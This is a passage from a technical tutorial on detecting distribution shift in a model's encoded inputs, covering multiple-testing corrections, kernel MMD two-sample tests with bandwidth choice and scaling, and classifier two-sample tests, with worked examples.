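| 512 | 0.0001 | 0.315 | 269 |

Going from 1 to 512 features makes each test 512 times stricter but raises the required sample size only by a factor of about 2.7, because c(a) contains the logarithm of the level. Each doubling of the number of features adds about 19 inputs for every 100 that a single feature would need.

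Despite the stricter Bonferroni threshold, a 512-feature encoder is worth choosing over a 32-feature one if its most affected feature shows a gap at least 18% larger than the smaller encoder's. That could easily happen if the smaller encoder drops the affected part of the image, but not if the additional features mostly repeat the first 32.

### Correlated features

The union bound adds up the false alarm probabilities of the individual tests. When two features tend to give false alarms on the same windows, the sum counts those windows twice, so the actual false alarm rate falls below α. With α = 5%, the rate for 32 independent features is 4.9%, a negligible loss. For 32 copies of one feature, it is only 0.16%, because all 32 tests amount to a single test at level 0.05/32.

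Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, point out that this happens whenever BBSD uses the softmax outputs of a two-class classifier. The outputs sum to 1, so the test on one repeats the test on the other. The Bonferroni correction unnecessarily halves the level of each test, so the false alarm rate is at most 2.5% when the operator asks for 5%.

A threshold above α/K can guarantee a false alarm probability of at most α only if something is known about how the p-values depend on each other, because the bound is exact for some kinds of dependence. For example, if the p-values are uniform and no two of them can be at or below α/K on the same window, the overall false alarm probability is the sum of the K individual ones, which is α.

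Šidák's correction assumes independence and replaces α/K with 1 − (1 − α)^(1/K). For 32 features, this raises the level only from 0.00156 to 0.00160. Hemerik warns that the correction can allow too many false alarms if the p-values are negatively correlated.

Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt instead estimated a threshold for each dataset. They split the source data at random 100 times, ran the shift test on each pair of halves, and used the 5% quantile of the p-values as the threshold. On 21 tabular datasets with ten kinds of simulated shift, the test then tended to need smaller samples to detect a shift, whether the features were classifier outputs or the raw columns.

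For the two-class datasets, the new threshold averaged 0.089, compared with Bonferroni's 0.025. Duplicate outputs explain only the increase from 0.025 to 0.05. The remaining increase suggests that the KS p-values were too large. A likely cause is ties, since the classifier is a random forest and its probabilities may take only a limited number of values. The formula for the threshold assumes continuous values, and with ties the KS test raises fewer false alarms than it should.

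An estimated threshold also has sampling error. Even if it were estimated from 100 independent splits, its false alarm rate would vary around 5% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

### Permuting the smallest p-value

A permutation test can account for correlation without modeling it. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) describes one such test, minP, and credits it to Westfall and Young (1993). It is an ordinary permutation test whose statistic is the smallest of the K p-values. The statistic is recomputed for every split, and small values count as extreme.

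Each split keeps every encoded vector whole, so correlated features stay correlated. If all 32 features were copies of one another, the smallest p-value would behave like a single p-value, and the permutation test would apply level 0.05 to it. With the KS test, the operator can use the largest gap across features as the statistic without computing individual p-values. All features have the same sample sizes, so the largest gap always has the smallest p-value.

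Rabanser and colleagues avoided less conservative rules because these typically require assumptions about dependence. A permutation test doesn't require those assumptions, only the independent draws that the ordinary KS p-values already assume. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* notes that in general minP controls errors only in the weak sense, meaning when every null hypothesis is true. Weak control is enough for a monitor that only has to decide whether there has been any shift.

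Permutation can take a lot of computing time. Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, spent nearly 12 days on permutation for three tests applied to 15,279 genes, because they needed extremely small p-values and used up to 100 million permutations for some genes. For a monitor that compares one combined p-value with 0.05, 999 permutations are enough. If it instead permuted each of 512 features separately and applied Bonferroni, it would need more than 10,000 permutations before any p-value could fall below the corrected threshold of about 0.0001.

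### Combining the p-values by formula

The remaining methods need only the list of p-values. Simes's rule, proposed in 1986, sorts the p-values so that p₍₁₎ is the smallest and raises an alarm if p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/K for any k from 1 to K. The case k = 1 is Bonferroni's condition, so the rule raises an alarm whenever Bonferroni does and sometimes when it doesn't. It also solves the problem of duplicates, because if all K p-values are equal, the condition for k = K is p ≤ α.

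The false alarm rate of the Simes test is exactly α for independent uniform p-values. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate (2022)* credits Sarkar (1998) with extending the guarantee to a form of positive dependence. Hemerik considers the test usually valid in practice and says a counterexample is quite hard to find. Hommel's version guarantees validity under any dependence by dividing all the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. This factor is about 4.1 for 32 features, so the threshold for the smallest p-value is about a quarter of Bonferroni's. *Post hoc inference via joint family-wise error rate control (2017)* calls this version "exaggeratedly conservative".

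Liu and Xie's Cauchy combination converts each p-value pᵢ to tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π), which follows a standard Cauchy distribution if pᵢ is uniform. The statistic T is the average of these values, and the combined p-value is 1/2 − arctan(T)/π. The average of standard Cauchy variables is also standard Cauchy if they are independent or all equal. For dependence between these extremes, Liu and Xie prove that the ratio of the actual false alarm rate to α approaches 1 as α approaches 0. At α = 0.05, the false alarm rate is only approximately α, though it was usually close in their simulations.

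Their proof assumes that every pair of test statistics follows a bivariate normal distribution, which KS statistics don't. Long, Li and colleagues (2021) relax this assumption in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures* and verify the new conditions for six standard models of dependence. They also show that, under certain conditions, the test has at least as much power as a test based on the smallest p-value when the number of p-values grows without limit. Large p-values are a practical risk for shift detection because a p-value of 0.999 contributes −318 to the sum and cancels one of 0.001. KS tests on features with many ties readily give p-values close to 1.

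Multiplying an average of the features' p-values by a suitable factor gives a valid p-value under any dependence. The plain mean is not valid without such a factor. With two features, p₁ might be uniform and p₂ equal to 2α − p₁ whenever p₁ is below 2α, and equal to p₁ otherwise. Both p-values are then uniform, but their mean is at most α with probability 2α, twice what a valid p-value allows. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, cite Rüschendorf's proof that doubling the mean always suffices. They add that e times the geometric mean is also valid, as is e ln K times the harmonic mean of K p-values for K above 2. By their calculations, a factor of 2 ln K is enough for the harmonic mean when K is at least 10.

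Three invented sets of p-values for 32 features show the differences clearly. In the first set, one p-value is 0.001 and the others are 0.5. In the second, ten are 0.01 and the others are 0.5. In the third, all 32 are 0.04. The entries are the combined p-values, capped at 1.

| Method | One at 0.001 | Ten at 0.01 | All at 0.04 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.032 | 0.32 | 1 | Any dependence |
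| Simes | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.04 | Independence or positive dependence |
| Simes with Hommel's factor | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.16 | Any dependence |
| Cauchy | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.04 | Approximate, for small α |
| Twice the mean | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.08 | Any dependence |
| 2 ln K times the harmonic mean | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 | Any dependence |

Bonferroni gives an alarm only in the first case, while Simes and Cauchy give one in all three. The averages with a full guarantee give none. This agrees with *Testing with p-values* (2020), which warns that doubling the mean p-value often has less power than Bonferroni unless the p-values are very highly correlated.

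Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the p-values, is unsafe for an encoder because it assumes the p-values are independent. With 32 copies of one feature, its false alarm rate at a nominal 5% would be about 27%. If the encoded vectors are available, a permutation test on the smallest p-value looks like the best choice. If only the p-values are available, Simes is a reasonable substitute. Bonferroni is still attractive because it is simple, and the permutation test would hardly improve on it when the features are nearly independent.

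### Few features or many

The smallest p-value is a good statistic when the shift clearly changes a few features. Suppose 32 independent features have variance 1 and the mean of one of them moves by 1. The true KS gap for that feature is 0.38, and the threshold falls to this value with about 49 inputs in each sample. If a shift of the same total length is spread equally over all 32 features, each mean moves by 0.18. The KL divergence is the same, but the gap in each feature is 0.07, and the threshold doesn't fall to that until each sample has about 1,440 inputs. In practice the test would need fewer inputs than that, because any of the 32 features could cross the threshold by luck, but it would still need several times 49.

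The Simes and Cauchy methods reduce this disadvantage but don't remove it. The result also depends on the encoder's coordinates, because rotating the encoded space can turn a shift in one feature into a small shift in all of them. Softmax outputs at least have natural coordinates, since a surge in one disease will mainly affect the predicted probabilities of that disease and of those the classifier confuses with it.

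### Changes only in how features vary together

None of these methods can detect a shift that leaves the distribution of each individual feature unchanged. Suppose two features are normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.9 in the reference distribution, and a processing fault removes the correlation. Each feature still has the same distribution, so every univariate test raises an alarm only at its false alarm rate, however large the samples. If the encoder had supplied the sum and difference of the two features instead, the fault would have raised the variance of the difference from 0.2 to 2, which is easy to detect. A kernel test on the original pair could also detect the change.

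In *Feature Shift Detection*, Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) studied attacks that cause such a shift deliberately. An attacker controls one sensor in a network and replays its readings from a previous day, which look normal on their own but no longer agree with the other sensors. They simulated 25 dependent sensors and shuffled the readings of one sensor in the target sample. A method succeeded if it both detected the attack and identified the compromised sensor.

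Separate KS tests with a Bonferroni correction had a success rate of 0.00 at all four strengths of dependence. They were bound to fail because shuffling a column doesn't change its distribution. The best method compared the distribution of each sensor given the readings of the others. It succeeded in 96% of attacks when the dependence was strongest and in 13% when it was weakest, which shows that the samples contained enough evidence to find the attack.

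This blind spot disappears under label shift if the matrix of average softmax outputs for each label is invertible. By the same argument as for hard predictions, any label shift then changes the mean of at least one output, and a KS test on that output will detect the shift given enough data.

### What a significant feature locates

Testing each feature separately gives the operator a list of the features that changed, using Holm's procedure to limit false entries. The list locates the change only within the encoding. If feature 17 of a random projection is significant, the change involves a signed sum of about 28 pixels scattered over the image. A feature of an autoencoder may depend on every pixel. Kulinski and colleagues object to encoders in general because reducing the dimension removes the information needed to find the affected inputs. In their sensor network, each feature is a physical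 device that an engineer can inspect.

Softmax outputs are easier to read because each one belongs to a class, but they must sum to 1. If the probability of pneumonia rises, other probabilities must fall, so a single change can make several features significant. Rabanser and colleagues tried to identify the responsible images by looking for those whose removal from the sample would most increase the overall p-value, and found the results unremarkable.

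## Testing all features together with a kernel

A test has to compare whole encoded vectors to detect a fault that changes only the correlation between features. A kernel test does this by measuring how similar the vectors are to one another. If the reference and target samples come from the same distribution, a reference vector should on average be as similar to a target vector as to another reference vector.

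### Kernels and mean embeddings

A kernel's similarity score k(u, v) is formally an inner product (a generalised dot product) between the points that u and v map to in some other space, which may have infinitely many dimensions. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖²/(2σ²)).

The kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls, with a similarity of 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ.

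Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, call a distribution's average position in the kernel's space its mean embedding, so the MMD is the distance between two mean embeddings. Nobody has to compute these positions, because expanding the squared distance leaves only kernel values:

MMD² = E k(u, u′) + E k(v, v′) − 2 E k(u, v).

Here u and u′ are independent draws from the encoded reference distribution, and v and v′ from the encoded target distribution. For n reference vectors and m target vectors, the unbiased estimate replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

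(1/(n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(uᵢ, uⱼ) + (1/(m(m − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(vᵢ, vⱼ) − (2/(nm)) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(uᵢ, vⱼ).

The first two sums leave out each vector's similarity to itself, because including it would push the estimate upwards. As a result, the estimate can be negative when the samples are alike.

The earlier permutation example compared brightness readings of 2, 3, 5 and 6 with readings of 7, 8, 9 and 12. With σ set to 3.5, the average similarity is 0.779 within the reference sample, 0.724 within the target sample and 0.426 between them, so the estimate is about 0.65. No other split of the eight readings gives a larger value, and only swapping the two samples gives the same one, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The one-sided test on the difference in means gave 1/70 because it tested only for an increase.

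The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition of the MMD as the largest difference between E f(u) and E f(v) over all functions f whose norm in the kernel's space is at most 1. Gretton and colleagues call the function that gives this largest difference the witness function. Its value at any point is proportional to the point's average similarity to the reference distribution minus its average similarity to the target distribution. An operator can estimate this value at each encoded target image, and the images with the lowest values lie where the target sample is most over-represented. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is also a largest difference in means, but over a different set of functions, which take a single number as input.

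### What a characteristic kernel can detect

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that the MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal. Gretton and colleagues list the Gaussian and Laplace kernels as characteristic, and *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (2026) adds the inverse multiquadric and Matérn kernels. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic, because it can't separate two distributions with the same mean and variance but different tail weights.

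The linear kernel, u·v, is weaker still, because its MMD is the distance between the two mean vectors. It would miss a fault that changed only the correlations between features. Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning*, apply it to the last hidden layer of a neural network and note that the kernel this gives isn't characteristic for a fixed network. They rely on training the network so that a difference between the distributions appears as a difference between the means.

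With a Gaussian kernel k applied to the output of an encoder φ, the test can detect any change in the encoded distribution, given enough data. It can't recover information the encoder has discarded, such as the sharpness in the earlier example. k(φ(x), φ(x′)) is still a kernel on the inputs, but it is characteristic on them only if φ gives every input a different encoding. A continuous encoder can't do that when it compresses 50,176 continuous pixel values to 32 features.

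Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) point out in *MMD-FUSE* that a kernel that ignores unimportant features may have more power in practice than a characteristic one, even though it misses some differences between distributions. A Gaussian kernel applied to an encoder's output is one such kernel.

A characteristic kernel also doesn't guarantee power at any particular sample size. Gretton and colleagues show this with a construction that limits the power of every two-sample test. For example, suppose q picks at random from a fixed list of 10,000 images drawn from p. A sample of 100 images from q has about a 61% chance of containing no repeats (the paper's bound of 63% is slightly too high), and without repeats it looks exactly like a sample from p. But the two distributions are very different, since q can produce only those 10,000 images.

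### The test, step by step

1. Encode the n reference inputs and the m target inputs with the frozen encoder.
2. Compute the kernel value for every pair of the N = n + m encoded vectors, and store the values in an N × N kernel matrix.
3. Compute the MMD² estimate. This is the average off-diagonal entry of the reference block plus that of the target block, minus twice the average entry of the block between them.
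4. Shuffle the "reference" and "target" labels among the N vectors, keeping n of one and m of the other, and recompute the estimate from the same matrix. Repeat this B times.
5. Count the number b of shuffles whose estimate is at least as large as the original. The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), and the operator raises an alarm if it is at or below α.

The encoder runs only once on each input, because shuffling the labels changes which kernel matrix entries go into each average but not the entries themselves. If n = m, including the diagonal in the estimate does not change the p-value, because both versions of the estimate increase with the total similarity within the samples and so rank the splits identically.

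The plus-one correction matters most when B is small. If there is no shift and there are no ties, b is equally likely to take any value from 0 to B. With 100 shuffles and α = 0.05, using b/B as the p-value would raise an alarm whenever b is 5 or less, so the false alarm rate would be 6/101, or 5.9%. With the correction, an alarm requires b to be 4 or less, and the rate is 5/101, or just under 5%. With 999 shuffles, the corrected rate is exactly 5%.

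### A change in correlation

Suppose an encoder produces two features, each with a standard normal distribution. They are independent in the reference distribution but have a correlation of 0.8 in the target distribution. Neither feature's own distribution has changed, so KS tests with a Bonferroni correction gain no power at any sample size.

The MMD does change. With σ = 1, each of its three terms is an expectation of exp(−‖w‖²/2), where w is the difference between two independent normal vectors. If w has covariance matrix S, this expectation is 1/√det(I + S).

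- For two reference vectors, S = 2I and the determinant is 3 × 3 = 9, which gives 0.3333.
- For two target vectors, S is twice the target covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. The determinant is 4.6 × 1.4 = 6.44, which gives 0.3941.
- For one vector of each kind, S is the sum of the two covariance matrices. The determinant is 3.8 × 2.2 = 8.36, which gives 0.3459.

So MMD² ≈ 0.3333 + 0.3941 − 2 × 0.3459 ≈ 0.036. Correlated vectors are more similar to one another than independent vectors are, because they cluster along a diagonal.

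Whether 0.036 is large depends on the noise in the estimate. For two samples of m inputs each, Gretton and colleagues give the variance of the unbiased estimate under the null hypothesis as

2 E[h²]/(m(m − 1)), where h = k(u, u′) + k(v, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(u′, v).

Similar integrals give E[h²] = 4(1/5 − 1/4 + 1/9), or about 0.244. With 100 inputs in each sample, the standard deviation of the MMD² estimate without a shift (the null standard deviation) is 0.0070, and the true MMD² is about five times that. A test at α = 0.05 typically rejects when the estimate exceeds a threshold between 1.6 and 2 null standard deviations. The test would detect this shift more than 90% of the time, according to a normal approximation.

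### Exact and large-sample guarantees

The limit on the false alarm rate holds at every sample size, as it does for any permutation test on exchangeable data. Biggs and colleagues cite a theorem of Hemerik and Goeman (2018) that covers any number of random shuffles. In *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023) prove the same guarantee for the wild bootstrap, a common alternative that they show is equivalent to using a restricted set of permutations.

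The guarantee of power is only asymptotic. With a characteristic kernel, the test is consistent against any fixed change in the encoded distribution.

Gretton and colleagues also describe thresholds based on the estimate's large-sample distribution. That distribution is an infinite weighted sum of chi-squared-type terms whose weights depend on p, so they approximate it by fitting a curve to its moments or by resampling the pooled data. Neither method is exact in a small sample. In one experiment with 25 tissue samples in each group, the resampling version gave false alarms 0.9% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

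A different pair of thresholds from the same paper is valid at every sample size and for every distribution, but very conservative. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1 and m inputs in each sample, the better of them requires the version of MMD that includes the diagonal to exceed

√(2/m) × (1 + √(2 ln(1/α))).

With m = 100 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.488, so the squared estimate must exceed 0.238. Detecting the shift in correlation, which has an MMD² of 0.036, would take more than 600 inputs per sample with this threshold and about 38,000 with the companion threshold for the unbiased estimate. Gretton and colleagues compared gene activity in healthy and tumour tissue, using 25 tissue samples per group and 12,600 measurements of each. Both tests missed the difference every time, while the resampling test missed it 1% of the time.

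### The median rule

The MMD estimate tends to zero when σ is close to zero, because every vector is then similar only to itself, and when σ is very large, because all vectors are then equally similar. Gretton and colleagues compromise by setting σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. They call this a heuristic and leave open how best to choose σ.

Setting σ from the pooled distances in the tested data doesn't affect the false alarm rate of a permutation test, because shuffling the labels leaves those distances unchanged and every shuffle uses the same σ. Biggs and colleagues extend this argument to anything learned from the pooled inputs without their labels. An operator who instead picked the σ that gave the largest MMD for the actual split would have to repeat the search for every shuffle.

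The rule also has several versions. The formula above divides the squared distance by 2σ², while some papers divide it by σ². Rabanser and colleagues print a kernel that divides the squared distance by the median distance itself. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) print the same kernel in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* and run their tests with the Alibi Detect software package. Used as printed, this kernel makes the result depend on the features' units. For 32 independent standard normal features, it would give a typical pair a similarity of about 0.0004, compared with 0.61 under the formula above. The software may well scale distances differently from the printed formula, so an operator should check the code before comparing results.

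### One changed feature among 512

Suppose an encoder produces 512 independent features, each with variance 1, and the mean of one feature shifts by 1. Each sample contains 100 inputs.

The true KS gap for that feature is 2Φ(0.5) − 1 = 0.383, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The Bonferroni threshold for 512 features is 0.315. The observed gap halfway between the old and new means has a standard deviation of about 0.065, so testing each feature separately detects the shift at least about 85% of the time.

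For the kernel route, the squared distance between two independent vectors averages 2 × 512 = 1,024 and varies little around that value, so the median rule gives σ² ≈ 1,024. For d features and a shift of length δ, the same kind of integral as before gives

MMD² = 2(1 + 2/σ²)^(−d/2) × [1 − exp(−δ²/(2(σ² + 2)))].

With d = 512 and δ = 1, the true MMD² is about 0.00059, which is about one and a half times the null standard deviation of 0.00038. A test at α = 0.05 rejects only when the estimate exceeds about 1.7 null standard deviations, so its power is slightly below one half.

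A different bandwidth of this order or larger would hardly help. When σ is large compared with the spread of each feature, the ratio of MMD² to its null standard deviation is approximately

mδ²/√(8d),

which doesn't contain σ. Here it equals 100/64, or 1.56. A Gaussian kernel this wide effectively compares the two sample means, and every unchanged feature adds noise to that comparison. This is the loss of power in high dimensions that Reddi and colleagues found. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) likewise cites a result that the bandwidth doesn't affect performance under the median rule.

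The table compares the two routes on four shifts, with 100 inputs in each sample and α = 0.05. The bandwidth is 1 for the change in correlation and follows the median rule for the other three shifts.

| Shift | Largest true KS gap | KS threshold | MMD² divided by its null standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 2 features goes from 0 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.209 | 5.08 |
| One of 32 features moves by 1 | 0.383 | 0.267 | 6.15 |
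| One of 512 features moves by 1 | 0.383 | 0.315 | 1.55 |
| Same total shift spread over 512 features | 0.018 | 0.315 | 1.55 |

With 32 features, both routes detect the shift easily. In the third row, the kernel test does worse because so many features are unchanged. In the last row, each mean moves by only 0.044, so the per-feature route has almost no chance of detecting the shift. The kernel result is unchanged because a Gaussian kernel depends only on distances, which rotating the encoded space doesn't alter.

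An operator who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect can run both methods at α/2 each. The union bound keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α. Splitting α this way loses little sensitivity, since with 512 features the KS threshold rises only from 0.315 to 0.326.

### When the median distance is the wrong scale

The median rule works badly when the distributions differ on a scale much smaller or larger than the typical distance between points. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) demonstrates this with a simulated dataset called Blobs. Most of the variance in Blobs is unrelated to the difference between the distributions, which occurs on a smaller scale.

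Classifier embeddings could easily have this structure, because a good classifier places its classes in separate clusters. Suppose nine equally common classes form standard normal clusters in two dimensions, centred on a 3 × 3 grid with 10 units between neighbours, and the shift raises the correlation between the two coordinates from 0 to 0.8 within every cluster. With a bandwidth of σ = 1 and 500 inputs in each sample, MMD² is about 0.0040, or nearly five null standard deviations. The median distance is about 14, which mostly reflects the spacing of the clusters. At that bandwidth, MMD² is about 0.000003, or 0.002 null standard deviations, and the test would need hundreds of thousands of inputs to detect the shift. The finding that bandwidth doesn't matter for shifts in the mean therefore doesn't extend to shifts in general.

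### Combining bandwidths without splitting the data

One way to choose a kernel is to optimise it on half of the data and run the test on the other half. This also works for kernels built from trained neural networks. It leaves fewer inputs for the test, which is a drawback when a monitor receives only 200 images a week. Optimising and testing on the same data without a correction is worse, because the kernel will have fitted some of the chance differences between the samples.

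MMDAgg, introduced by Schrab and colleagues, uses all the data for every bandwidth. It runs one permutation test per bandwidth and raises an alarm if any of them rejects. A second set of permutations adjusts the individual test levels so that the overall false alarm rate is at most α at every sample size. These levels can be higher than the α/r that a Bonferroni correction would give each of r bandwidths, because tests with neighbouring bandwidths largely duplicate one another. In the experiments, adding bandwidths did not reduce power, even with collections of up to 12,000 kernels, and the combined test roughly matched the best single kernel in the collection.

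Schrab and colleagues also prove that MMDAgg is close to the best possible test in a worst-case sense. They consider differences between two densities that have a certain degree of smoothness s. The smallest difference that a test can reliably detect in d dimensions shrinks in proportion to

N^(−2s/(4s + d)),

where N is the total number of inputs. No test can improve on this rate, and MMDAgg achieves it, up to an iterated logarithm, without knowing s. The rate itself is discouraging. With s = 1 and two features, an operator needs 8 times as much data to halve the detectable difference. With 32 features, the factor is 2¹⁸, or about 262,000. Real shifts may be far easier to detect than the worst case, but choosing the bandwidth well doesn't remove the cost of extra dimensions.

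MMD-FUSE, from Biggs and colleagues, combines the bandwidths into a single statistic and needs only one set of permutations. Taking the largest raw MMD² would be a poor way to combine them, because its noise differs between bandwidths. In the cluster example, the null standard deviation is 0.0008 at σ = 1 and 0.0013 under the median rule, so noise at the useless bandwidth could hide a real effect at the useful one. MMD-FUSE first divides each estimate by a measure of the size of its kernel values that doesn't depend on the labels. It then combines the r normalised values f₁, …, fᵣ in a soft maximum,

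(1/λ) ln[(1/r) Σᵢ exp(λ fᵢ)].

This value lies between the true maximum and that maximum minus ln(r)/λ, so it stays close to the result for the best bandwidth when λ is large and moves toward an average when λ is small. Biggs and colleagues report that the test's power compares well with that of MMDAgg and that it takes less computation.

Later methods change the statistic or the set of kernels.

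- *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines several MMD estimates by their Mahalanobis distance from zero, which accounts for their variances and correlations.
- *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) puts a modified MMD, called NAMMD, into the soft maximum of MMD-FUSE.
- *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) fuses ordinary kernels with quantum ones.
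- *Gaussian Approximation for High-Dimensional Weighted and Two-Sample U-statistics with Size-Dependent Kernels* (2025) studies tests based on the largest normalised MMD over a range of bandwidths, and supplies large-sample approximations for them.

*Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) combines tests over a grid of bandwidths and regularization values. The regularization controls how much weight the test gives to directions of low variance in the kernel's space. The penalty for the Bonferroni correction across the grid is only a factor of log log N, which is about 1.7 for 200 inputs and 2.6 for a million. For kernels of finite smoothness, which exclude the Gaussian, a single bandwidth achieves the optimal rate when combined with a number of regularization values proportional to log N. The paper still recommends varying both the bandwidth and the regularization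 in practice.

Given these tests, an operator's only reasons to keep the median rule as the sole bandwidth are simplicity and comparability with older results. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) notes that power depends strongly on the data's representation as well as on the kernel. For a monitor, that representation is the encoder's output.

### The cost of comparing every pair

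The kernel matrix grows with the square of the number of inputs. Two samples of 1,000 have about 2 million distinct pairs, and two samples of 10,000 have about 200 million. Because of this growth, Rabanser and colleagues used at most 1,000 target inputs for the kernel test, compared with up to 10,000 for the per-feature tests. A monitor can avoid some of the computation by storing the reference block of the matrix and reusing it for every window. With 10,000 reference inputs and windows of 200, it then computes about 2 million new kernel values per window, although each shuffle still sums entries from the whole matrix.

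Gretton and colleagues also propose an estimate that takes time linear in the sample size. It computes h on two reference vectors and two target vectors at a time, never reusing a vector, and averages the results. It uses almost no memory, so it can run on a stream of data. Its distribution approaches a normal one, so the test does not require permutations. Its null variance is 2 E[h²]/m, which is m − 1 times that of the full estimate.

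In the correlation example, the linear-time estimate would need about 9,900 inputs in each sample to reach the same ratio of MMD² to noise as the full estimate with 100. Both would then use just under 20,000 kernel values, so the linear-time estimate saves no computing here and needs about 100 times as much data. Gretton and colleagues recommend the full estimate for small samples, so a hospital that collects a few hundred images a week has no reason to use the linear-time one. They recommend the linear-time estimate when data are plentiful, and on three of their four datasets the linear-time test reached a given miss rate with much less computing.

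*B-tests* (2013) compromises between the linear-time and full estimates by dividing the samples into blocks of B vectors, computing the full estimate within each block, and averaging the results. The null variance is 2 E[h²]/(m(B − 1)), which equals that of the linear-time estimate when B = 2 and that of the full estimate when B = m. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, blocks of 100 require a hundredth as many kernel values as the full matrix and give about a tenth of the linear-time estimate's standard deviation.

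Random Fourier features avoid the matrix altogether. Despite the name, they are not features of the encoder. For a Gaussian kernel,

MMD² = E |E e^(iω·u) − E e^(iω·v)|²,

where the outer expectation is over random vectors ω from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/σ in each coordinate. The operator draws R of these vectors, computes the average cosine and sine of ω·u and ω·v in each sample, and averages the squared differences. The cost is proportional to NR. With R = 500 and 10,000 inputs in each sample, this means 10 million projections instead of 200 million kernel values. The vectors ω don't depend on the labels, so a permutation test remains valid. However, the approximate kernel is no longer characteristic, because finitely many averages can't determine a distribution.

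*A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) uses the Nyström method, which approximates the mean embeddings from a small subset of the data. Gretton and colleagues had considered similar approximations in 2012 but didn't know how they would affect the threshold. Permutation deals with that problem because it sets the threshold using the approximate statistic itself. A version of MMDAgg compresses the samples first. Biggs and colleagues note that it runs in near-linear time and in theory has the same detection rate as the full test, though under stronger assumptions about the data. Most other fast tests have weaker guarantees of power.

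## Encoders trained to tell the two samples apart

An operator can finalize every encoder described so far before any target input arrives. PCA, an autoencoder and a deployed classifier each keep the information that serves their own training objective, and a shift may affect only the information they discard. An operator can instead wait for the target sample and train a network to find what distinguishes it from the reference sample. This encoder adapts to the shift that occurred, but training it uses target inputs that could have gone into the test.

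### Why fitting and testing need separate data

Suppose there are 512 independent features with variance 1, no shift, and 100 inputs in each sample. The two sample means still differ a little in every feature, and the vector between them has a length of about 3.2. An encoder that projects the inputs onto this vector puts the two means 3.2 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them assigns about 95% of the inputs to the correct sample. The gap is about 23 standard errors, so an ordinary test on the same inputs would strongly reject the hypothesis of no shift, even though it is true. On new inputs, the gap would be close to zero, and the threshold would assign about half of them to the correct sample.

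Shuffling the labels doesn't solve the problem if the encoder stays the same, because it was trained on the real labels. Retraining it after every shuffle would make the permutation test valid again, but would require training about a thousand networks. The test might still have no power, since a network large enough to memorise the labels would separate every shuffled pair of samples as perfectly as the real pair.

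The usual solution is to split both samples, train the encoder on one part and run the test on the other. The encoder then doesn't depend on the test inputs, so the false alarm guarantees for fixed encoders apply. But the test has fewer inputs. In the earlier example of two features whose correlation rose to 0.8, the squared MMD was about 5.1 null standard deviations with 100 inputs in each sample, but only 2.5 with 50. A trained encoder has to make the shift clear enough to make up for this loss.

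### Classifier two-sample tests

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) study the simplest version in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. They trace the idea to a 2003 paper by Friedman. Rabanser and colleagues call it a domain classifier and include it in their benchmark. The method has five steps.

1. Label the reference inputs 0 and an equal number of target inputs 1.
2. Shuffle the labelled inputs and split them into a training set and a test set.
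3. Train a binary classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare the accuracy with chance.

Without a shift, an input contains no information about its label, so the number of correct predictions among n test inputs follows a binomial distribution with success probability 1/2. With 200 test inputs and α = 0.05, an alarm requires at least 113 correct predictions, or 56.5%. The samples need equal sizes because a classifier could otherwise beat 50% by always predicting the larger one.

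If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the test's power is approximately

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where z is the 1 − α quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.645 for α = 0.05. For a classifier with 60% accuracy, this gives a power of 0.64 with 100 test inputs, 0.89 with 200 and 0.99 with 400. Moving inputs from the test set to the training set raises ε but lowers n. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as a trade-off between flexible classifiers, which find more complicated differences, and simple ones, which need less training data.

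Training an encoder to tell the samples apart can reduce the test's power when the shift is simple. Suppose an encoder gives 32 independent features with variance 1, the mean of one feature moves by half a standard deviation, and each sample has 200 inputs. The best possible classifier would be 60% accurate. A classifier trained on half of the data, with its direction set by the difference between the two training means, would be only about 55% accurate, and the test's power would be roughly 0.45. A kernel test with a wide bandwidth on the same 32 features uses all the data and has a power of about 0.8. With 512 features, the trained classifier's accuracy would fall to about 52%. A fitted encoder is more useful for differences that a standard test on fixed features doesn't measure well.

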